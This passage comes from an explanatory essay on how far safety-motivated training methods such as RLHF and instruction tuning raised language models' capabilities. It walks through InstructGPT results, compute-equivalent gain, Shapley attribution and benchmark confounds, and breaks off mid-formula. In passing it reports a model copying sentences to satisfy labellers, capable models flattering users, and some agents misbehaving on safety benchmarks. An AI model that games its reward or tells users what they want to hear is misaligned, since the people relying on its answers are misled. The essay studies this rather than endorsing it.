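# How Much of AI's Capability Gains Came from Safety-Motivated Techniques

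## Which techniques began as safety work, and what it means to credit them

AI safety researchers developed some of the training methods that make the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude more useful. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and alignment is the branch of it that tries to make them do what people intend. The best known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, and the researchers' employers announced the work as safety research. Five years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the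 technique with making ChatGPT's success possible.

A method meant to make AI safer also helped it sell. Researchers disagree about how much it helped, and about how much the methods that followed it have added. They disagree partly about the evidence, and partly because they count different things as safety research or are asking different questions when they talk about credit.

### From base model to assistant

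A developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text instead of answering as an assistant would. Lambert shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush's name and then with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops. The base model already had the fact, and post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, is partly elicitation, which means bringing out abilities that a base model already has. Lambert thinks this description fits light post-training well but fits today's heavier post-training less and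 less.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a retrained version of its GPT-3 model, set the standard recipe, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe step by step. It starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers, the data set covered about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Christiano and colleagues had turned scores into predictions with a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which for two answers A and B comes to:

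P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the reward with its penalty as:

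R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and ρ the original model, while β sets how strongly π is penalised for moving away from ρ. Without the penalty, training for high scores would lead to incoherent text. However, the penalty does not correct poor judgments by labellers. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise articles, it learned to copy whole sentences, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

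Later techniques change where the training signal comes from. With AI feedback, a model replaces the human judge, often applying a list of written principles. A critique model points out flaws in an answer, either to help human raters or to supply a training signal. Red-teaming data pairs prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour with the responses the developer wants. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which spread after late 2024, doesn't use preferences. Instead, a verifier checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs code, and rewards correct work. Leading models now go through many rounds of such training.

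### Who developed them, and why

The idea of learning from human judgment is older than its use in safety research. Lambert traces it to TAMER, a system in which an agent learned from people's scores of its actions. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of academic work on ratings and rankings, and they say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. They claimed scale as their own contribution. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement from human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one evaluator taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

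Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for wanting this. First, many goals, such as cleaning a table, are hard to write down as a formula, so a method that needs no formula would let machine learning be used for more tasks. Second, a formula that only roughly captures a goal can produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person, a problem they connect to wider worries about misaligned AI. The companies' announcements give more emphasis to the second reason. OpenAI opened with it and presented the project as the work of its safety team, in collaboration with DeepMind's. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, likewise introduced the research by way of DeepMind's technical AI safety team.

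When Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, they called reward learning for language a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe". At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied models of human preference as a way to build an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the models to do what people want, and they also saw RLHF as a building block for supervising systems more capable than humans. They acknowledge that companies routinely tune models on human data, but say their own work has a different purpose.

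AI feedback has similar origins. Its best-known form is Constitutional AI, introduced by Anthropic in 2022. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay that encourages capabilities researchers to work on alignment problems, credits Constitutional AI with improving safety and treats its extension to answer quality as an open problem. The essay places critiques under scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models whose work people cannot easily judge. Lambert describes red teaming as a process of assessing a model's safety. Ouyang and colleagues suggested using a similar process to produce training data, in which labellers would look for a model's worst behaviour, label it and add it to the data set.

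Based on this record, AI feedback, critique models and red-teaming data count as clearly safety-motivated. So does early RLHF, although it had a second aim from the start. Its motivation was mixed by the time of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained largely on prompts from its customers. DPO is academic work with a technical motive. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes RLHF as complex and often unstable, and offers DPO as a simpler replacement.

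Stated motives are weak evidence that a technique began as safety work. Ouyang and colleagues define alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intentions, which includes following instructions, and by that definition nearly any improvement to an assistant is alignment work. A company also has an incentive to describe product development as safety work.

Instruction tuning is harder to classify. OpenAI's alignment team used it to prepare models for RLHF, while other groups were tuning models on public language tasks to raise their scores on tasks the models had not seen. Both used much the same method, and there is no better reason to credit one motive than the other, so "mixed" is the only fair label.

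Answer verifiers are difficult to credit for a different reason. The Tülu 3 project named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model. Its aim was to improve capabilities in areas such as mathematics and code. But Lambert writes that the newer methods build extensively on RLHF's infrastructure and ideas, and he expects people to see RLHF as the step that led developers to invest in reinforcement learning for language models at all.

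Any total depends on which techniques count as safety work. A count limited to human feedback, AI feedback, critique and red teaming omits instruction tuning, the stage that first teaches a model to answer questions. Including it credits safety research with a good part of the difference between a base model and a usable assistant. If descent from RLHF is enough to qualify, safety research also gets some of the credit for reasoning models such as R1, whose reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. That seems too generous, because nearly every method in machine learning descends from some other, and by the same rule the academics who studied preference learning before 2017 could claim credit for RLHF. It is more defensible to report instruction tuning separately, and to judge RLHF's contribution to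 training with verifiable rewards by asking what would have happened without RLHF.

### The alignment tax and its opposite

Alignment researchers long expected safety to involve a tradeoff. Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk in which Paul Christiano credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Askell and colleagues describe the concern as the possibility that an aligned model may be weaker than a raw or unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses a broader definition that also counts developers' time and extra computing power. Benchmarks can measure only the narrower kind of tax, the capability lost when a developer trains a model to be safer or better aligned.

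Askell and colleagues tested how an alignment prompt affects capability. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each task and compared scores with and without them. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did significantly worse with the conversations, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did noticeably better. On Lambada, a language test, the conversations lowered scores slightly, by nearly the same amount at every model size. Whether the prompt helped or hurt thus depended on the model and the test, as the heading of their discussion, "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", suggests. A prompt is a much lighter intervention than RLHF, though, and they warned that heavier ones might still reduce performance.

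*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by Jan Leike, a leader of the InstructGPT project, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and delay before release. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The whole process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse code and data. For performance, Leike proposes measuring how much extra computation an aligned model needs to recover its old level. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. But he judged the performance tax to be well below zero for most uses when measured by usability, because base models are so hard to work with.

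*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, applies the term to systems whose alignment properties make them more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which every leading laboratory adopted. The post attributes this to competitive pressure rather than concern about catastrophe. One commenter objected that raters in RLHF reward answers for being both helpful and harmless, and that if a company told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably lose no capability and might gain some. The post's defenders replied that the capability gain is integral to how RLHF works and far exceeds any loss from refusals.

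Both sides can be right about the alignment tax, because they use different baselines. RLHF may well show a negative tax when the trained model is compared with its base model, but the harmlessness part of the training may show a positive tax when the comparison is with a model trained the same way for helpfulness only. A figure for the tax therefore means little unless its baseline is stated.

### Contribution, share and counterfactual effect

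People who argue about what safety research has done for capabilities are often answering different questions. One is whether a technique improves a given model, and by how much. Researchers can settle this, at least for one model and one set of tests, by training the model with and without the technique.

Even a technique that greatly improved one model may account for a small part of total progress, because models have also improved through more data, more computing power and better designs. Post-training also includes work unrelated to safety. Lambert describes a small model from the Allen Institute whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when the institute revised its post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. This shows how much post-training can improve a model, but not how much of the gain came from preference training, let alone from safety research.

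The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had done the safety research. Suppose a technique adds ten points to a model's score, and a product team would otherwise have found it a year later. The technique's contribution is ten points, but its counterfactual effect is ten points for one year, plus whatever resulted from the head start. If a cruder substitute worth seven points was available all along, the effect falls to three points for that year. No experiment on a model can reveal the length of the delay or the quality of the substitute, because those depend on what other people were working on and what they would have tried next.

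If alignment research makes powerful AI systems arrive much sooner, that drawback has to be weighed against its benefits, and some of the research may not be worth doing. Most alignment researchers do not seem to accept a general rule against such work. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that the field should avoid research with some chance of advancing capabilities. The survey did not measure how much alignment research advances capabilities.

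The same question applies to alignment research done by AI systems. In his essay, Leike suggests that a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for these systems, since they don't have to compete for customers. But the methods they discover could end up in products, as RLHF did, and a lab that automated its alignment research would then also speed up its capabilities progress.

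## How a gain is measured and divided between techniques

Researchers estimate a technique's contribution in four main ways. They test a base model against its tuned version, train a model with and without the technique, ask people which of two models gives better answers, or work out how much extra computing power would have produced the same improvement. These methods often give different answers for the same technique, and none of them shows how to divide a gain that several techniques produced together.

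### Comparing two models

The simplest way to measure a gain is to give the same test to a base model and to the assistant that a developer built from it, then compare their scores. The difference measures the combined effect of all post-training, and it varies greatly between tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models' scores with roughly the best scores that post-trained models reach for the same pretraining compute. The base models were already close to those scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge, but far below them on difficult mathematics and instruction following. An average "gain from post-training" therefore depends heavily on which tests it includes.

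An ablation narrows the comparison to one ingredient. The researcher trains the model with the full recipe, trains it again without the ingredient, keeps everything else the same and subtracts one score from the other. Many papers instead add ingredients one by one. DeepMind did this with six techniques on a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, its system for programming contests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model solved 6.7% of problems at the start, then 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2% after each addition. The third technique, which gave the model tags and ratings for the problems, seems to have lowered the score by 0.9 percentage points, though a difference this small may be noise. The figure also measures only the technique's effect on top of the first two, at one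 model size, and the technique might have helped at another place in the sequence.

Ablations are the best evidence for the contribution of a single technique, because they come closest to a controlled experiment. They take a lot of compute, so researchers tend to run them on small models, and the results may not hold for large ones. An ablation also can't measure the counterfactual effect, which depends on how capable models would be if the technique had never been developed.

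Tests with an answer key are a poor measure of whether people find an assistant useful, so developers also measure win rates. Judges see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that can also convert a win rate into a difference in score. A win rate of 75% corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points, the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models in a similar way from its users' votes.

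A win rate depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judges. It also doesn't show why people preferred an answer, which could be more accurate or just more agreeable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models' ratings on Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.62 with a general capability score drawn from twelve standard benchmarks. For MT-Bench, which uses a language model as the judge instead of people, the correlation was 0.79. People like capable assistants, so a better win rate may simply reflect a more capable model. Win rates also favour RLHF, because it trains a model to win such comparisons, so Davidson and colleagues consider them an overly optimistic measure of its benefit.

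### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on one benchmark may be a much bigger achievement than ten points on another, and even on a single benchmark the points are not equal. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

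score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The slope α differs between benchmarks. If α is 1, raising a score from 90% to 95% takes 0.75 units of capability, more than the 0.41 needed to go from 50% to 60%. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images.

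Davidson and colleagues chose training compute as the common unit instead. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model without the technique, using compute C as efficiently as possible, and record its score p.
2. Train a model with the same compute C, apply the technique, and record its score p*.
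3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Calculate CEG = C′/C.

A CEG of 5 means that the technique improves performance on this benchmark as much as using five times the training compute would. The technique may still be less useful overall, because it may improve only one ability, while extra compute tends to improve many.

Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers rather than running their own experiments, and these results often gave only a lower bound on the CEG. If a small model with the technique beats a large model without it, the CEG is at least the ratio of their training compute. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on some mathematics tests by more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did.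 Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so their compute differed by a factor of 540/62, and the CEG was at least about 9.

Where the published results contain no such pair, a shortcut gives an estimate. It assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

P = a + b log C

Take two models without the technique, the larger of which used r times as much compute. The gain from scaling is then b log r, so b equals the gain from scaling divided by log r. A technique that adds some number of points is worth the increase in compute for which b log(C′/C) equals the same number of points. Substituting for b gives:

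CEG = C′/C = r^(gain from technique / gain from scaling)

Suppose a model scores 40 and another with ten times the compute scores 50. A technique that adds 5 points to the smaller model has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10^(5/10), or about 3.2. One that adds 10 points has a CEG of 10, and one that adds 20 has a CEG of 100.

Because the gains are in the exponent, small errors in them can change the estimate greatly. Davidson and colleagues used the shortcut for LATS, a method that lets a model search through many possible courses of action. GPT-4 had used perhaps ten times the compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 15 points higher on a question-answering test. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier method, which the shortcut converts to a compute increase of 10^(39/15), or about 400 times. If the gap between the two GPT models had been 20 points, the result would have been about 90 times.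 Davidson and colleagues call their estimate very uncertain because it rests on only two data points.

The straight line is itself doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues found that the scores attainable after post-training follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, rising steeply in the middle and flattening towards a ceiling. On the flat part, scaling adds almost nothing, so the CEG becomes very large. For Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers, the shortcut gave a CEG of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark when the model also took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues considered some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high. A large CEG can therefore mean either that a technique helps a lot or that compute barely helps on that benchmark.

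The error can also go the other way. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting with newer models of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, they got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, they got 0.05, as if the technique were equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%. Yet the prompting helped most on Aqua. The formula gave a misleading result because the larger model happened to do worse on Aqua than the smaller one, which made the gain from scaling negative.

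The drop from 9 to less than 2 on the other benchmarks has two likely causes. Most of those benchmarks were less mathematical than the tests in the PaLM study. Google had also trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, so the model was weak for its compute and the prompting looked better by comparison.

CEGs also change with the size of the model. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps large models more, so an estimate from a small model may not hold for a large one. A CEG can reasonably be defined as either the extra compute that an unimproved model would need to catch up or the compute that a developer could save by using the technique, and these two amounts can differ.

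Selective reporting pushes published CEGs upwards. Researchers have reason to choose benchmarks on which their technique does well, and they are more likely to include a larger model for comparison when it makes the technique look good. Davidson and colleagues then generally kept the highest CEG for each benchmark. The highest lower bound is the most informative, but choosing it also selects the model size at which the technique looks best. The choice of benchmark can matter more than anything else. InstructGPT's CEG was above 3,900 on preference ratings, but there was no gain on many language benchmarks.

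Finally, the CEG counts only training compute. LATS needed about 80 times as much compute to answer each programming problem, and its CEG doesn't include this. The CEG also leaves out the work of the people who write examples or rank answers, which is a large part of the cost of RLHF. So a CEG gives a rough idea of a gain's size, especially when many estimates agree, but a single estimate is weak evidence. Controlled experiments on one family of models would remove many of these problems.

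### Dividing a shared gain

Even perfect measurements would not settle how much credit each technique deserves. Suppose instruction tuning alone adds 20 points to a base model's score, RLHF alone adds 15, and the two together add 25. The combined gain is smaller than the sum because both techniques teach some of the same things, such as answering the question, which the model only needs to learn once.

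One way to assign credit is to remove each technique from the full recipe. Without RLHF, the gain falls from 25 to 20 points, so RLHF gets 5 points. Without instruction tuning, it falls to 15, so instruction tuning gets 10. These credits sum to 15, and the 10 points that either technique could have supplied go to neither. Another way is to add each technique to the base model by itself. Instruction tuning then gets 20 points and RLHF gets 15, which sum to 35 because the overlap is counted twice.

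The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids both problems by averaging over every order in which a developer could add the techniques. Instruction tuning adds 20 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so it gets 15. RLHF adds 15 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so it gets 10. The credits sum to the combined gain of 25 points.

| Rule | Instruction tuning | RLHF | Sum |
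|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each from the full recipe | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Add each to the base model alone | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Add instruction tuning, then RLHF | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a gain that meets the following four conditions. The credits must sum to the whole gain. Two techniques that make the same difference in every combination must get the same credit, and one that never makes a difference must get none. If the scores on two tests are added together, each technique's credit for the total must be the sum of its credits on the separate tests.

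The rule has two drawbacks, although these conditions sound fair. It gives every order the same weight, so half the weight in this example goes to a recipe in which RLHF comes before instruction tuning. OpenAI used the opposite order for InstructGPT, which would give instruction tuning 20 points and RLHF only 5. The rule also requires a score for every combination of techniques. Ten techniques would require 1,024 models, counting the untouched base model, and no developer is likely to train them all.

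The result also depends on what counts as one technique. Suppose the developer has two sets of example answers, and either set alone gives the full 20 points from instruction tuning. If each set counts as a separate technique, RLHF's Shapley credit falls from 10 points to 8.3, even though the models are the same. Any attempt to add up safety research's share therefore requires someone to decide where one technique ends and the next begins.

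The choice of rule should depend on the question. RLHF contributes 5 points if the question is how much worse a finished product would be without it, with everything else unchanged, and 15 if the question is how much a developer with only a base model would gain from it. Neither figure is the counterfactual effect of RLHF.

The same overlap explains why CEGs may not multiply. Under the straight-line assumption, multiplying CEGs is the same as adding points. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, instruction tuning in this example has a CEG of 100 and RLHF has one of about 32. Their product is about 3,200, but the combined gain of 25 points gives a CEG of only about 320. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined CEGs usually fall well below the product, though they found few studies that measured techniques both separately and together.

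### What distorts the comparisons

A comparison between a base model and a tuned one is reliable only if the base model was tested well. Base models are sensitive to the wording and layout of a prompt, and a researcher who wants to show an improvement has little incentive to find the best prompt for them. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The true improvement was unclear in most of them, because the papers reported much lower scores for the original models than the models' developers had published. Some of the trained models scored lower than the original models did when tested properly.

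*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 base models improved by about 60% on mathematics questions when they were given only the question, without the usual prompt template. When a template is unsuitable, part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning may come from repairing the damage the template did.

A fairer test gives both models the same prompts, once in each model's preferred format. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reports such a test of how well base and aligned models predict human behaviour. The base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both kinds received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the aligned model's chat format. The difference therefore came from training rather than the prompt format.

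Another possible explanation for the Qwen result is that Alibaba had included questions with their answers in the pretraining data. Other developers have said that they do something similar. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) notes that the technical reports for several models describe instruction data in pretraining, and that the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma chose their pretraining data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method that ranks pretraining documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions.

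A base model of this kind already has some of the benefits of instruction tuning, so comparing it with its tuned version understates how useful instruction tuning is. The same practice can make newer base models look better than older ones even if they are not better in general. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models and found that, for the same pretraining compute, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. After they trained all the models on the same practice material for each test, the gap shrank to half a point on both, which was not statistically significant. When they gave the practice material only to the older models, those models' scores rose by about the size of the original gap.

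Practice for a test can also inflate the apparent benefits of post-training. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied versions of a Qwen mathematics model that various teams had tuned for reasoning, with reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's. They familiarised every model with the test through reinforcement learning, first on a single question with a known answer and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded each model for giving its own most common answer. The gap then almost disappeared. Models that had learned from the answers of DeepSeek's stronger R1 model kept an advantage, so at least some post-training seems to have added more than familiarity.

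The other 27 points still had value. The procedure gives the base model some reinforcement learning of its own, which is part of what the comparison was supposed to measure. It is a good way to find out whether a technique created a new ability or only elicited an old one. But customers don't retrain a model before they use it, so an ability that the developer has already elicited is a real improvement for them. The gap before the adjustment is the better guide to a product's usefulness, provided that the base model had a reasonable prompt.

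Safety benchmarks raise a different problem because many of them mainly track general capability, as Ren and colleagues showed in 2024. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and found the weighted sum of those scores that varied most between models. This sum explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

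The correlation with capability was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Three tests of social bias correlated only weakly with capability. More capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, and resistance to this kind of flattery had a correlation of −0.67 with capability. Ren and colleagues called presenting a capability improvement as progress on safety *safetywashing*, and argued that alignment with human preferences, as the usual benchmarks measure it, is hardly distinct from capability.

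Their results are a good reason to distrust claims that a technique is safety research because it raises TruthfulQA scores, but they are weaker evidence that safety techniques improve capabilities. The models differed in size, data and training, so a correlation across them doesn't show what would happen to one model if its developer added a particular technique. Measuring that effect requires an ablation that tests safety and capability separately.

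Later work suggests that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend heavily on how it is scored and which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when the score covered both safe and unsafe records. When the score covered only safe records, the correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models but fell to 0.16 after more models were added. Ren and colleagues tested 26 models, only slightly more than this study, so their individual correlations may be less precise than they look.

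Results from other agent benchmarks conflict. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), more capable models generally behaved more safely in long computer tasks, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Some of the disagreement may come from crude scoring. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, which treats trivial and dangerous lapses alike.

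## Instruction tuning and human feedback: the gain in usefulness

The strongest claims about how much safety techniques improved language models go back to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study. In its best-known result, people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result held up under several checks, but the estimates later researchers based on it are much less certain.

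### The experiment

Ouyang and colleagues took three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and tuned each in three ways. Some models received only instruction tuning, others then went through RLHF, and a third group had RLHF mixed with further training on GPT-3's original text. The name InstructGPT normally refers to this third group. The researchers used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for all the RLHF runs, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

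About 40 contractors wrote the example answers, ranked the models' outputs and did most of the final judging. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after screening them for, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive text and how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so a single prompt could yield up to 36 pairs of answers for training the reward model. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

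Most of the prompts for RLHF came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Almost half asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions made up 12% and brainstorming 11%. The final test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

The contractors' instructions prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, even above truth and harmlessness, but prioritized truth and harmlessness in the final test. If this change affected the results, it probably put the tuned models at a disadvantage, because they had learned from the earlier priorities.

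Plain GPT-3 continues text instead of following instructions, so it would have been too weak a baseline on its own. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would get GPT-3 to follow the customer's request. The team kept the one the reward model scored highest and used this "prompted" GPT-3 as a second baseline.

### What the raters preferred

The largest InstructGPT model won 85% (±3 percentage points) of its comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% (±4) of those with prompted GPT-3. In log-odds, these are leads of 1.7 and 0.9. A good prompt thus closed about half of the gap without changing the model, so this half of the gain was purely elicitation of abilities GPT-3 already had. It was still useful to customers, who no longer had to find such a prompt themselves.

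RLHF also added something that imitation had not. InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter model that had received only instruction tuning.

The test prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier models of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same result, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. They also hired contractors who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Overfitting to a few people's tastes therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though the new contractors came from the same two vendors.

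Some of the gain shows up in results that are easier to check than overall preference. In tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the given text, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits more often, such as a request for two paragraphs or less. It answered questions about computer code and followed some instructions in French, although about 96% of its tuning data was in English. GPT-3 could do both, but only with more careful prompting.

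The improvement in safety was smaller. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The difference disappeared without that request, and when the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. These results are consistent with a model that had learned to follow instructions, and they make the first large application of RLHF look more like a gain in usefulness than in safety.

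### Instruction data from outside OpenAI

Other research groups had assembled large sets of instructions from public language tasks. To test whether these would work as well, the InstructGPT team tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0. Raters found both models about as good as the prompted GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%.

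Those two win rates combine the effect of better data with that of RLHF, which the FLAN and T0 models never received. The comparison with OpenAI's instruction-tuned model shows the effect of the data alone more clearly. The FLAN model won only 30% of the time against that model, and the T0 model 27%, even though OpenAI's data covered only about 13,000 prompts. So the choice of examples mattered a great deal, apart from anything preference learning added.

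Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why models trained on public data sets did worse than InstructGPT. Public data sets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and short questions, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The public sets also lacked the variety of real users' requests. Both reasons concern OpenAI's customers, and the contractors who judged the answers came from the team that had written OpenAI's examples. The models might well have ranked differently on a test of classification tasks.

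### What the tuning cost

Instruction tuning and RLHF took far less compute than pretraining. OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Instruction tuning the largest model took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and the RLHF run for InstructGPT took 60, or 1.6%. Davidson and colleagues put the total for tuning at about 0.31% of pretraining compute. Their estimate is lower partly because it leaves out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into RLHF, which doubled the training time.

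Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of task their customers had. RLHF had done more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size had, and data collection and all the training runs together had cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

The argument holds for a company that already has a large base model and has barely tuned it, as was true of OpenAI in 2022. It concerns the return on the next dollar spent, and the first dollars spent on tuning probably bring the largest gains. It also depends on pretraining, since tuning was cheap partly because the base model already had most of the abilities customers wanted.

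### Losses on standard tests

RLHF made the models worse at several standard language tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. The table gives the scores they reported for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
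| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging what follows from a text (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The likely cause is that RLHF rewarded the model only for its answers to customers' prompts. Few customers asked for translations from French or for short answers copied from a passage, so training could weaken those skills without lowering the reward.

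The team's remedy was to keep some pretraining going. At each step of reinforcement learning, the model also practised predicting the next word of texts from GPT-3's original training data, and the two sets of adjustments went into the model together. Training then maximised:

average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(z)

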